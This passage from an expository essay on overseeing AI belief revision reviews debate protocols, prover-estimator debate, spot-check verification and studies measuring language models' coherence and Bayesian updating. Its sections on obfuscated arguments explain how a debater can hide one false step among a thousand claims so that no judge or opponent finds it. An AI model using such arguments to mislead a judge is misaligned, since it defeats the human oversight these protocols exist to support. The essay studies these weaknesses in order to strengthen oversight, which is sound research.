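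An overseer can therefore reasonably ask the agent to prove that its credences are coherent by producing the list of scenarios, though even a perfect list wouldn't show that they are accurate. If the agent can't produce one, she has reason to look further, but the list may exist and be hard to find. If every statement involves at most two questions and the connections among them form no loops, a computer can quickly determine whether a list exists, so here too the loops cause the difficulty. She would also have to allow for rounding, since credences of 0.33 in each of three slots sum to only 0.99.

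### Letting an opponent choose what to check

So far the overseer has had to find the fault herself, but others could look for it on her behalf. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and that a person then judge which of them gave the most true and useful information. If one system defended the credences about the councillors, the other would only have to tell the judge to add up the three chances of agreement. She would then check one sum that she might never have thought of herself.

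In their first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When competing systems chose the pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four pixels and from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six. The judge saw no more pixels than before, so the improvement came from who chose them.

The same idea can let a judge check a very long piece of reasoning with little work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describe how it might work for a calculation with a million steps. The first system states the calculation's result at the halfway point. Its opponent flags one half as containing a mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds a single step is left, and the judge checks it.

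In a faster version, called cross-examination, the first system writes out every step and its opponent names one that is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how much of the record the judge has to read. For a calculation with a million elementary steps, the judge reads about 23 bits. Twenty identify the step the opponent named, and three give that step's claimed result and its two inputs. The number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

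Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to compare debate with direct judging. A judge with limited time who reads one system's answer can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a seemingly much larger class that contains everything a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

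A single local check is therefore enough to verify a whole calculation, provided that an opponent has examined all of it and would find any mistake. In these proofs the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent always finds a mistake if there is one.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that real opponents cannot always locate the flaw in a bad argument. They had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. The debater with the wrong answer could often build a long argument containing a fatal mistake that the other debater could not find. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but every step looked likely to be right. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They did not test systematically whether other experts could have found the mistakes.

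*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Computers can quickly tell that a number several hundred digits long is not prime, but they may have no practical way to find its factors. Suppose one debater claims that such a number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that there is no factor in the first range, none in the second, and so on. The other debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it would have to factor the number to say which.

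A debater can make a similar argument for almost any false claim F. The debater picks a statement S that neither side can settle and claims both "S is true" and "if S is true, then F is true". The first claim is false if S is false, and the second is false if S is true, so exactly one of them is false, but nobody knows which. By splitting the claims further with more such statements, the debater can produce a thousand claims, only one of which is false. A judge who checks one at random will miss the false claim 999 times in 1,000.

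This matters even when the agent is honest, since it can still produce a long, almost correct argument for a wrong forecast. The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because many true conclusions need them. If an opponent objects, "One of your thousand steps must be wrong, but I don't know which", the judge can't tell from the objection alone whether it is right.

### Writing the whole argument out

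Later protocols try to restore the guarantee for debaters with limited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) require the first debater to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. An opponent can then find a mistake in a reasonable amount of time by going through the steps as a careful person would. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is.

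In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan is to find studies, exclude those with clear flaws, and combine the rest. When the first debater excludes a study, it must also estimate the probability that a person would agree the study is flawed, say three quarters. If the opponent challenges this estimate, the judge asks human raters, and the first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

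Like Ought's literature review, this plan would let one trial count twice if two papers reported it. In a further version of the protocol, the debater proposes and justifies the plan, so an opponent that noticed this gap could attack the justification, though the judge would still have to agree that the gap matters.

When human judgements are uncertain, the guarantee also requires a limit on how much small errors can add up. In an argument with a thousand steps, an error of one part in a thousand at each step could produce a completely wrong conclusion even though no step would fail a check. The limit is expressed as a number K. If the probability of every human judgement shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the conclusion must shift by less than K times that amount. The number of judgements needed grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is well below the square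 root of the number of steps.

"A fixed number" can also be large. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would collect roughly 20 million opinions on the disputed step even if K were 1. Researchers rarely try to keep the constants small in proofs of this kind, and a practical version could surely use far fewer opinions, but the proof does not show that a handful would be enough.

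The protocol's most demanding requirement is that the argument be written out in full. Debate was attractive because the debaters could explore a small part of an enormous argument and leave the rest unwritten, which this protocol doesn't allow. The protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if those judgements are wrong for some questions.

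### Putting probabilities on the pieces

Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, drops the requirement that the opponent find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. The prover then chooses one subclaim to pursue and marks the estimator's probability for it as too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer. The prover earns points whenever it is right about the direction of the error, judged by the estimator's own probabilities one level down and, at the end, by the person's answer.

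Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be the one, so it gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9 and the conclusion, which needs all ten, a probability of zero. The prover has to pursue one subclaim and will probably pick a true one. The estimate of 0.9 was only slightly too low for that subclaim, so the prover earns little. If the prover splits that subclaim in the same way, the estimator's next error will be around 0.01.

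The estimator needs a probability for each combination of subclaims because separate probabilities would be misleading. Ten independent subclaims, each with probability 0.9, would all be true with probability 0.35, but here they can't all be true. A full table of combinations is also coherent by construction, so it could never contain the credences about the councillors. But ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and the computing power the proof allows the estimator grows with 2^(3q) for q subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to split its argument into a few pieces at a time.

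Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the prover in this game is wrong, an estimator with somewhat more computing power can keep the prover's average score low. They also prove that if the prover is right, it can win, but only if it knows the answer to every subclaim in its argument and the argument is stable. Stability means that if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion drawn from them is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors depend on one another. The smaller ρ is, the more stable the argument.

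An argument that rests on a majority of studies is stable. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a sixth of all studies would have to be overturned before the majority was in doubt. This argument has a ρ of 4. A chain of ten premises that must all be true, like the earlier example with ten premises at 0.99, has a ρ of 10. The number of debates needed to train the systems grows with ρ^d, where d is the number of levels in the argument. With five levels, and ignoring constant factors, training takes about 1,000 debates for a ρ of 4 and 100,000 for a ρ of 10.

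The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected. The corrected theorem shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs one with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find the estimator some other way. The guarantee also concerns averages. Training should lead to a prover that is right on almost all questions, but the judge may still be wrong about any one of them, so an auditor who needs a verdict on a particular revision would get only indirect support.

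The prover loses if it can find only an unstable argument for a true conclusion. The designers accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true from false conclusions when the arguments for them are unstable. Some correct revisions will therefore fail an overseer's audit.

### Spot checks without an opponent

All these designs need an opponent that is about as capable as the agent and has a reason to tell the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that overseers can count on having such an opponent, so they ask what a single system could prove on its own. They model a task as a calculation that relies on many answers from a source such as human judgement or the web. The system argues for its result by exchanging messages with the overseer, who looks up only a few of the answers herself.

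They cite a proof that no such method works for every task. If the result depends on every answer being right, the overseer has to check every answer. But a method does exist for robust results, which stay the same even if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. Only a larger fraction of wrong answers could change such a result, and a random sample would probably catch at least one of them. If 5 percent of the answers are wrong, 60 random checks will find at least one about 95 percent of the time, whether there are a thousand answers or a million. The same 60 checks will miss every wrong answer about 94 percent of the time if only one in a thousand is wrong. The full method also requires the system to prove that it asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly.

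Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This works if the people make different mistakes. If they all read the same misleading article, the majority repeats its error, and the overseer counts copies of one source as independent evidence.

### Relevance as a long list of claims

Robustness and stability mean nearly the same thing, which is that a few errors could not overturn the conclusion. Local checks can confirm such a conclusion with little effort. An argument is also easy to check if it depends on one fact and the overseer knows which one. Checking is hard when an argument is long and any one of hundreds of claims, if false, would change the result.

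Holists can point out that belief revision always includes such an argument. If the agent at the waterworks concludes that the valve is at fault, it relies on the claim that nothing else it knows changes that conclusion. This claim has the same form as "this number has no factors". It has one part for every other belief, and all the parts have to be true, so ρ is as large as the number of beliefs.

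Debate still helps a good deal here. If the opponent mentions the roadworks, the judge can see that digging might have burst the pipe. She doesn't have to search a thousand beliefs, and neither she nor the agent has to recognise in advance that the roadworks matter. If the opponent overlooks them too, it can only give a general probability that the agent has missed something. That probability may justify lowering the agent's confidence, but it doesn't show which way the agent should revise its beliefs.

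Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the hope that problems fall into two classes. Mathematical proofs depend precisely on every step, and a proof checker can verify them. Scientific conclusions rest on a lot of noisy evidence and may be stable enough for debate. The claim that nothing else is relevant seems to belong to neither class, because it depends precisely on every piece and no proof checker can settle, for example, whether roadworks affect a water tank.

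### Judgements that do not break into pieces

Every method so far works only if the agent's reasoning splits into smaller claims that a person can judge, and some knowledge doesn't split easily. An engineer who has seen hundreds of burst pipes may recognise one from the shape of a pressure curve and be right nine times out of ten, yet be unable to give an argument that would persuade a layperson. Learned agents acquire much of their knowledge in a similar way, and the Othello model's "bag of heuristics" is an extreme example. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues leaves this as an open problem, since a very capable system might do calculations that have no written version short enough for people to check.

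The agent could construct an argument afterwards, but that argument may have little to do with why the agent reached its conclusion. It may also be much weaker than the agent's real grounds, in which case a judge would reject a good judgement. An overseer can instead assess the judgement as a whole, using the agent's track record on similar judgements. If the engineer has been right about 90 of the last 100 curves, the overseer can give the next verdict a credence of about 0.9. This works only for judgements that recur often and have outcomes the overseer can observe, which rules out long-range forecasts.

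Beliefs that support one another in a loop are also hard to check, because each debate follows one path down the tree of subclaims and never directly compares probabilities in two separate branches. Cross-examination partly fixes this by letting the judge or the opponent question separate copies of a debater that can't see one another's answers. If one copy relies on the street lights having been on last night and another relies on their having been off, the opponent can show the judge both answers, but it has to know which two answers to ask for.

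### What would settle the question

It is mathematically settled that pairwise checks are enough for coherence when the links between beliefs contain no loops, and that no fixed window is enough in general. The rest of the disagreement depends on facts about learned agents that nobody has measured well, including how their beliefs are linked. Researchers could change single beliefs in an agent, record which others change, and see whether the links form loops short enough for a modest window to cover or too long and tangled for that.

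Another question is whether opponents can find real mistakes. Researchers could collect long cases in which an agent revised its beliefs wrongly and the right revision later became clear, such as a forecast that counted one source twice. They would mix in cases where the agent was right, and give each case to an equally capable opponent and a judge with a fixed amount of time. The agents should have made the mistakes on their own, since Mukherjee and colleagues found that planted errors are easier to detect. If opponents still found the flaws as the cases grew from ten steps to ten thousand, local checks guided by an opponent would have passed a serious test. If their success rate fell steadily as the cases grew, or if they found wrong steps but not missing facts, the holists would be right about the cases that matter most.

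A further test would be to count how many correct revisions have stable arguments. If most do, an overseer could require stability and reject few correct revisions. If many instead depend on long arguments in which every step matters, she would have to either reject good conclusions or accept some that nobody can check.

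## Testing many answers against one another

The tables about the three councillors prove that credences can agree pair by pair and still be impossible as a set, but not that real agents have such credences. A model trained on a lot of sensible text might answer so consistently that this rarely happens. To find out, researchers ask a model many related questions, treat its answers as betting prices, and look for bets that cannot lose.

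### Turning incoherence into a number

In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a theorem that a finite set of credences fits some probability distribution exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. A Dutch book is a combination of bets, priced at those credences, that wins in every outcome. If a distribution fits the credences, every bet at those prices has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no combination of them can win in every outcome. To see the converse, picture each set of credences as a point in space. The points that fit some distribution form a solid shape with flat sides, and its corners are the possible outcomes. If a point lies outside the shape, a flat plane can separate it from the shape, and the numbers that describe the plane's tilt are the stakes of a Dutch book.

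Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned the theorem into a measurement. For a given list of events, they compute the largest profit a gambler could guarantee:

profit = max over stakes b of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the probability the model stated for event i, and bᵢ is the gambler's stake on it, which is negative if she bets against it. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. For any set of stakes, the inner part finds the outcome that is worst for her. The outer part picks the stakes that make this worst outcome as good as possible. Without the limit on the total stake, she could keep doubling every bet and the profit would have no maximum. The problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly, and it is small as long as there are few possible outcomes.

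The largest guaranteed profit also measures how far the model is from coherence. Suppose some coherent forecast differs from the model's by at most 0.01 on every event. No bets can guarantee a profit at the coherent prices, and switching to the model's prices adds at most 0.01 to the profit because the stakes total no more than 1. The guaranteed profit therefore can't exceed the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, measured as the largest change to any single answer. Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem from game theory to show that the two are always equal.

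In their example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share price would fall by no more than its usual daily variation, and 0.3833 that it would rise by less than that. Together these cover every way the price can stay within its usual range, so the probability of staying in range should be 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167. None of the three answers looks odd by itself, but a gambler can profit from them by buying a third of a bet on each part and selling a third of a bet on the whole range. If the price stays in range, she collects a third on one part and pays out a third on the whole. If it doesn't, no bet pays out. Either way she keeps the difference in prices, (0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3, or about 0.0111. Raising the probability of each part by that amount and lowering that of the whole by the same amount would make the answers consistent.

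### A hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar chose 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. They gave the model a stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, but usually not the company's name. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "the return does not fall in the lowest range". The model judged each event in a separate session, so it could not see its other answers. The researchers collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

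Every stated probability depended on the same 60 numbers, but the answers were often inconsistent with one another. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, did best, with the lowest average guaranteed profit, 0.002067. Its nearest coherent forecast was about a fifth of a percentage point away on average, which few users would notice, but on 6 of the 100 stock-days it was at least one percentage point away. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, 0.1994, so at least one of its answers typically had to move by about 20 percentage points to make the forecast coherent. The other models, including much newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell between these two averages, which differ by a factor of nearly 100. Each model ran with its provider's default reasoning settings, which may explain part of the spread.

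Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores from 0.1966 to 0.2157, because tomorrow's share prices are hard to predict. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two measures. The researchers could distinguish 101 of the 105 possible pairs of models by their coherence but only 32 by their accuracy.

Adding questions that linked two stocks, such as whether A would land in one range and B in another, raised GPT-OSS-120B's profit by 0.0024 on average. Extra questions can never lower this measure, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions. In each set, four questions asked about the ranges for stock A, and four combined a range for A with a range for B. In the linked sets, the four combinations together covered one of A's ranges without overlap, so their probabilities should have added up to the probability the model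 had already given for that range. In the dispersed sets, each combination used a different range of A, so no such sum applied. Incoherence was about 0.001 higher in the linked sets, and the difference was 0.002 in a similar comparison across two days.

The result is weaker evidence for the holists than it looks. The linked sets have an extra equation that errors in the answers can violate, so they would score worse even if the model handled every question equally well. The experiment still shows that an overseer who asks only loosely related questions will underestimate the incoherence.

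The errors were also not mainly noise. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95 percent of the time, and averaging the repetitions helped only a little. Small changes to the question mattered much more. Seven remarks from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", were tried as additions to the question. Most increased incoherence significantly, and irrelevant details could raise it tenfold. In one of the most harmful remarks, the person admitted ignorance about forecasting, then gave a gut feeling of around 70 percent. Such a remark presumably pulls every answer towards 70 percent, including the answers for an event and its opposite, which cannot both be 70 percent. Useful information could also do harm. A news headline about the company made the forecasts much less coherent, while a summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range made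 them more coherent.

### One format in the audit, another in use

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single prompt, the incoherence nearly vanished, and what remained was about as large as rounding would produce. So the model can answer coherently when it sees all the questions together, but it doesn't when they are asked separately.

An auditor should test the agent as people will use it, with separate sessions and with ordinary chatter and news in the prompt. A single prompt saves 13 calls and gives a clean result, but she would learn little from it about an agent that answers one user in the morning and another in the afternoon. The experiment by Krishna and colleagues with papers from the same clinical trial suggested the same conclusion.

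A developer could instead make the agent consider related questions together before answering any of them, which may well help. But Andrews and Sarkar supplied the list of related questions, and in ordinary work the agent would have to come up with its own.

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) found a similar gap between formats in four small models. Within each format, the models' answers to linked questions were nearly coherent, and the median profit from betting against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was only 0.0001. Bets that exploited differences between its answers to a yes-or-no question in Russian and the same question as true-or-false in English earned an average of 0.064. The average for the 1.5-billion-parameter version was 0.151. Dragonevskiy chose this comparison only after the planned measure had found almost nothing, so it needs repeating on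 larger models.

Training a model to predict text could plausibly produce this effect. Suppose two groups of authors disagree about a claim, and 80 percent of formal texts come from the group that accepts it, while 80 percent of casual texts come from the group that rejects it. A model that predicts text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal prompt and 0.2 after a casual one. These are correct predictions of what an author would write, but they are incoherent as credences about the claim, because a user's choice of style is no evidence about whether the claim is true. Training on more text of the same kind would not help, because the model already predicts it perfectly.

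Dragonevskiy also found that some of the larger Qwen models' coherence came from extreme confidence. The 7-billion-parameter model gave nearly everything a probability close to 0 or 1. An agent that is certain of every answer passes many coherence tests easily, as long as it doesn't contradict itself outright.

### Checks on selected relations

The linear program covers every consequence of probability theory for a list of questions, but most auditors will use something simpler. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) proposes ten checks, each of which tests one relation among a handful of forecasts. It too measures a failure by the profit a gambler could make from it, though in a different kind of market. A forecaster fails a check if its answers are at least as exploitable as giving a statement a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6.

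The researchers ran the checks on two sets of real questions, one from forecasting websites and one generated from news articles. For five of the checks, the table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on the website questions, and how strongly failures correlated with inaccuracy across the forecasters tested.

| Check | What must hold | o1-mini failed | Correlation with Brier score, website questions | Same, news questions |
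|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A statement and its opposite sum to 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording leaves the probability unchanged | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| And | "P and Q" stays within the limits set by P and by Q | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | P times "Q if P" equals "P and Q" | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence | P equals the weighted average of "P if Q" and "P if not Q" | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

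The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets, but the negation check correlated positively with accuracy on one set and negatively on the other. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters and acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. An overseer who picked a single convenient check could easily pick one that doesn't predict accuracy.

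Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair a forecaster. Their program asked a small model, GPT-4o mini, several related questions, then replaced its answers with ones that would leave a gambler no profit. The forecaster became more consistent on whichever relation the program had used, but it didn't reliably improve on the other relations or become more accurate. They also point out that a forecaster that answers 50 percent to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks.

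Training can produce this kind of forecaster. When Dragonevskiy penalised a small model for every profit it offered, two of the four runs collapsed. Some of the collapsed models gave everything a probability of 0.5, and others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but no longer followed the truth. Adding a reward for accuracy on known facts prevented collapse in 8 of 10 later runs. Passing a coherence test is weaker evidence once developers have trained the model on that test.

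Selected checks and the full program can disagree, since the councillors' credences pass every check on a pair but fail as a set. How much this matters depends on the number of possible outcomes. The one-day stock questions have four, so by Eduard Helly's theorem about convex shapes, any incoherent set of answers contains an incoherent group of at most four. Bets on the right four answers earn the full profit. An overseer could therefore detect any incoherence by checking all 1,001 groups of four. With two stocks there are 16 outcomes, and she might need to check up to 16 answers at once. With four days there are 256 outcomes.

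The main experiment shows that GPT-OSS-120B's answers look acceptable one at a time but fail in combination. Checking small, well-chosen groups of answers would catch all of these failures, so the result supports local checks more than the headline about Dutch books suggests. However, the experiment used a small world, and the researchers had already listed the relevant questions.

A coherence test of any width can be run before the outcomes needed to score forecasts are known, so it is one of the few ways to find fault with long-range forecasts today. Andrews and Sarkar asked about stock movements two, five and ten years ahead and found average profits of 0.007 to 0.008. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from 900 questions that can't be scored until 2028.

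### Why a change of mind should not be predictable

All these tests compare answers given at one time. An agent could pass them both before and after reading a report and still change its beliefs too much in response. To test the change, researchers use the martingale property, which requires a rational agent's expected future credence to equal its present credence.

The property follows from the rules of probability. Let H be a claim and E a piece of evidence that may or may not arrive. Then:

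P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The left side is the agent's current credence. The right side averages the two credences the agent might hold after learning whether E is true, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. In the resignation case, the agent starts at 0.1. It expects a report from the first outlet with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A report would raise its credence to 0.5, and silence would lower it to about 0.012. The average is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.012, which is 0.1 after rounding. If the agent expected its credence to be 0.2 tomorrow, it would already have reason to raise it to 0.2 today.

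A test based on this property can catch the copied report, which passes a check on each step. Suppose the agent's credence after the first report is 0.5. If the second newsroom works independently, its report will appear half the time, and the agent's credence will rise to 0.9 or fall to 0.1, averaging 0.5. If the second newsroom always reprints the first, the second report always appears and the credence always rises to 0.9. An overseer who collects many such cases will notice that the credence never falls. She can tell, without knowing who copies whom, that the agent misjudges second reports.

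She could not tell from this alone whether the agent is incoherent. It may really expect its confidence to fall half the time and be wrong about how the news business works. With real-world evidence, the test detects false expectations as well as incoherent ones, which is mostly an advantage in an audit. She would also need enough cases of the same kind, because a large number of truly independent reports would hide the pattern.

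### Whether reasoning hardens an opinion

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the idea to models that reason at length. They fitted a straight line to many cases:

change in credence = β₁ × starting credence + β₀ + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A rational agent's slope is zero. A slope of +0.1 means that if two claims start 0.5 apart, they end up 0.55 apart on average, because the agent grows surer of whatever it already favoured. He et al. call this belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that the agent tends to become less sure of its starting view.

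They asked six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, to forecast events, judge contested opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and decide from the reviews whether a conference should accept a paper. A model either reasoned alone or debated a copy of itself. Some prompts told it to think critically, and others told it to stick to its first view. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, rated from 0 to 1 how strongly the reasoning favoured the claim at each stage.

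When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt had positive slopes. The average slope per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions, and the effect of a small slope can add up over many steps. Telling the models to think critically hardly helped, with an average slope of 0.072 compared with 0.075 for no instruction. Debate gave mixed results. On forecasts, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative, but none differed reliably from zero.

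The forecasting results also suggest that greater entrenchment is associated with less accurate forecasts. Combinations with larger scores for entrenchment had worse Brier scores, and at an entrenchment score of about 0.04, the forecasts were worse than answering 50 percent every time. He and colleagues did not demonstrate the same link for paper reviews, which they attribute to noise in acceptance decisions.

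Errors by the judge model probably can't explain the positive slopes. If the judge accidentally rates a starting credence too high, the later change will look too low, which pushes the slope down. Noise could therefore produce some of the negative slopes. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) addresses this by using the previous reading of the agent's belief in place of the current one, since the two readings have separate errors. A harder objection is that a model that had made up its mind at the start might still write cautiously at first and firmly at the end. The judge would then record rising confidence when only the wording had changed.

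A slope of zero also doesn't show that an agent updates well. An agent that raised every credence by 0.05 would have a slope of zero, and so would an agent that never changed its mind. The biochemical study therefore adds a second test, which compares how much a belief moves with how much its uncertainty falls. For a rational agent, the two are equal on average. An agent fails this test if its beliefs swing back and forth without becoming more certain, or if it becomes certain before the evidence justifies it.

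### How far new evidence moves a model

He and colleagues studied what happens when a model reasons. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, studied what happens when it reads something new. In one of their cases, the text leads up to "My favourite author is", and they compute the model's probabilities for William Shakespeare and Jane Austen. They then insert "I prefer reading social observers" and compute them again. Separately, they compute how probable the model finds that sentence after each author's name. For two options c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, this gives:

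expected change = log [ P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂) ]

observed change = log [ P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x) ] − log [ P(c₁) / P(c₂) ]

Bayes' rule requires the two to be equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them over many cases, here 6,460 from ten categories. Every number comes from the model, so the coefficient measures whether the model's belief changes are consistent with its own assessment of the evidence, not whether that assessment is correct.

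The models had only basic training on text, without the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Their correlation coefficients rose steadily with size, from 0.477 for the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.743 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with nearly 15 billion parameters. A model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would still have a perfect coefficient of 1, so Imran and colleagues also reported how far the models moved. The models moved only 0.30 to 0.48 times as far as their own probabilities implied, with larger models generally doing better. The researchers suspect that the shortfall has something to do with the evidence sentences being much less probable than the names, but they leave the cause open.

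A model may also update well at first and then get worse. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used the coefficient on models playing games with hidden information. Early in a game, the beliefs researchers read from a model's internals changed more closely in line with Bayes' rule than the beliefs it stated. Over long games, the updates became less Bayesian. An audit based on a model's first few updates would miss this decline.

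### Asking the same question again and again

In another type of experiment, the only new input the model receives is its own output. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, describe a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model could predict the next patient's result directly, or it could first invent results for the other remaining patients and then predict. The invented results add no information about the drug, so the prediction should stay the same on average. Falck and colleagues ran simple artificial versions of this task on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The predictions held steady over short runs of invented data but drifted over longer ones.

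Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested models in conditions closer to normal use. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer each multiple-choice question repeatedly with their earlier answers in view, a procedure they call predictive resampling. After every answer, they recorded the model's exact probability for each option. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers first showed the model five answers it had given in separate sessions. Training the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones also reduced the drift.

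Kim and colleagues suggest that the settled probabilities are the model's real belief, which it needs a few answers to reach. Their accuracy figures make this doubtful when the model starts with no earlier answers. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama's settled belief picked the right option 50 percent of the time, against 78 percent when the researchers asked it directly. When Llama started with five earlier answers, its settled belief was also right 78 percent of the time. The stability is also a property of the average over many runs, which can stay constant while the agent's next move within a single run remains predictable.

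### Why the findings differ

| Study | What the model takes in | How the researchers measured credence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Its own reasoning | Another model's rating of the text | Opinions harden |
| Imran and colleagues | One new sentence | Output probabilities | Right direction in most cases, but too small |
| Falck and colleagues | Data it has invented | Repeated samples | Steady at first, drifts later |
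| Kim and colleagues | Its own repeated answers | Output probabilities | Drifts at first, steady later |

The two resampling studies used different models on different tasks, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. Language models are rarely asked to invent a long series of random-looking data, and a small bias in one item can affect all the later ones. A multiple-choice question has a few fixed options, and a model that has written the same letter several times has a strong cue to repeat it. Neither study used a current large reasoning model.

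Hardening opinions and weak reactions to evidence are easier to reconcile, because under-reaction alone can make opinions harden. Suppose the agent in the resignation case moves its log odds only half as far as it should. A report takes it from 0.1 to 0.25, and silence takes it from 0.1 to about 0.036. The average, weighted by the chance of each, is 0.074, lower than where it started. By symmetry, an agent that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.926 on average. Both have drifted towards the view they already held, and the slope between them is about 0.06, similar in size to the slopes He and colleagues found. Whether under-reaction hardens opinions in the reasoning models is unknown, since Imran and colleagues tested different models on different material.

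In all four studies, language models depart from ideal updating in regular ways that an overseer can measure over many cases. A fault hidden in any one revision can show up as a slope across a thousand, so she can find it without reading all of the agent's beliefs. But she needs many comparable revisions, and she will learn only that the agent tends to make a certain kind of mistake, not which revisions were mistaken.

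### What a clean result would leave open

An agent could pass every test in this group and still be badly wrong, because coherent beliefs can be inaccurate. The waterworks agent, for example, could have coherent beliefs about the pump, the valve and the pipe without ever having connected the roadworks with any of them.

A clean result also covers only the questions on the list. Adding a question can make a coherent set of answers incoherent, but never the reverse. An overseer who asks about the pump and the valve a hundred times in different words has still tested only a small part of the agent's beliefs. Her choice of questions has the same weakness as a step checker's choice of premises.

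Finally, the agent may not act on the probabilities it states. Andrews and Sarkar say they measure a property of responses, which may not match the model's beliefs. Imran and colleagues say much the same about output probabilities. A model might state incoherent probabilities about a valve and still send the engineer to the right place every time, or state coherent ones and send the engineer to the wrong place.

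### What would settle the question

Holists and step checkers disagree about how many answers must be examined together to find real incoherence, and researchers could measure this. Dragonevskiy describes a series of gamblers, the first allowed to bet on at most two answers at once, the next on three, and so on up to all of them. The guaranteed profit can only stay the same or grow as the limit rises. Researchers could ask an agent several hundred connected questions about a real job, each in its own session, and plot the profit against the limit. If a gambler limited to three or four answers could make nearly all of the possible profit, small consistency checks would be enough to find incoherence, provided that somebody chose well which answers to check together. If the profit kept growing as the limit rose into the dozens, the holists would be right that the incoherence is spread across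 the whole set of answers.

To test how beliefs change over time, the experiment needs evidence whose origin the researchers control. They could give an agent a long series of cases in which a second source is sometimes independent and sometimes a disguised copy of the first, and record the agent's credence after each report. A strong agent's credences should move unpredictably in both kinds of case. If they always rose after the copies, the researchers would have found a revision error with a statistical test that doesn't require access to the agent's other beliefs. They could then check whether the overseer finds the same error when the cases are unsorted, as they would be in practice.

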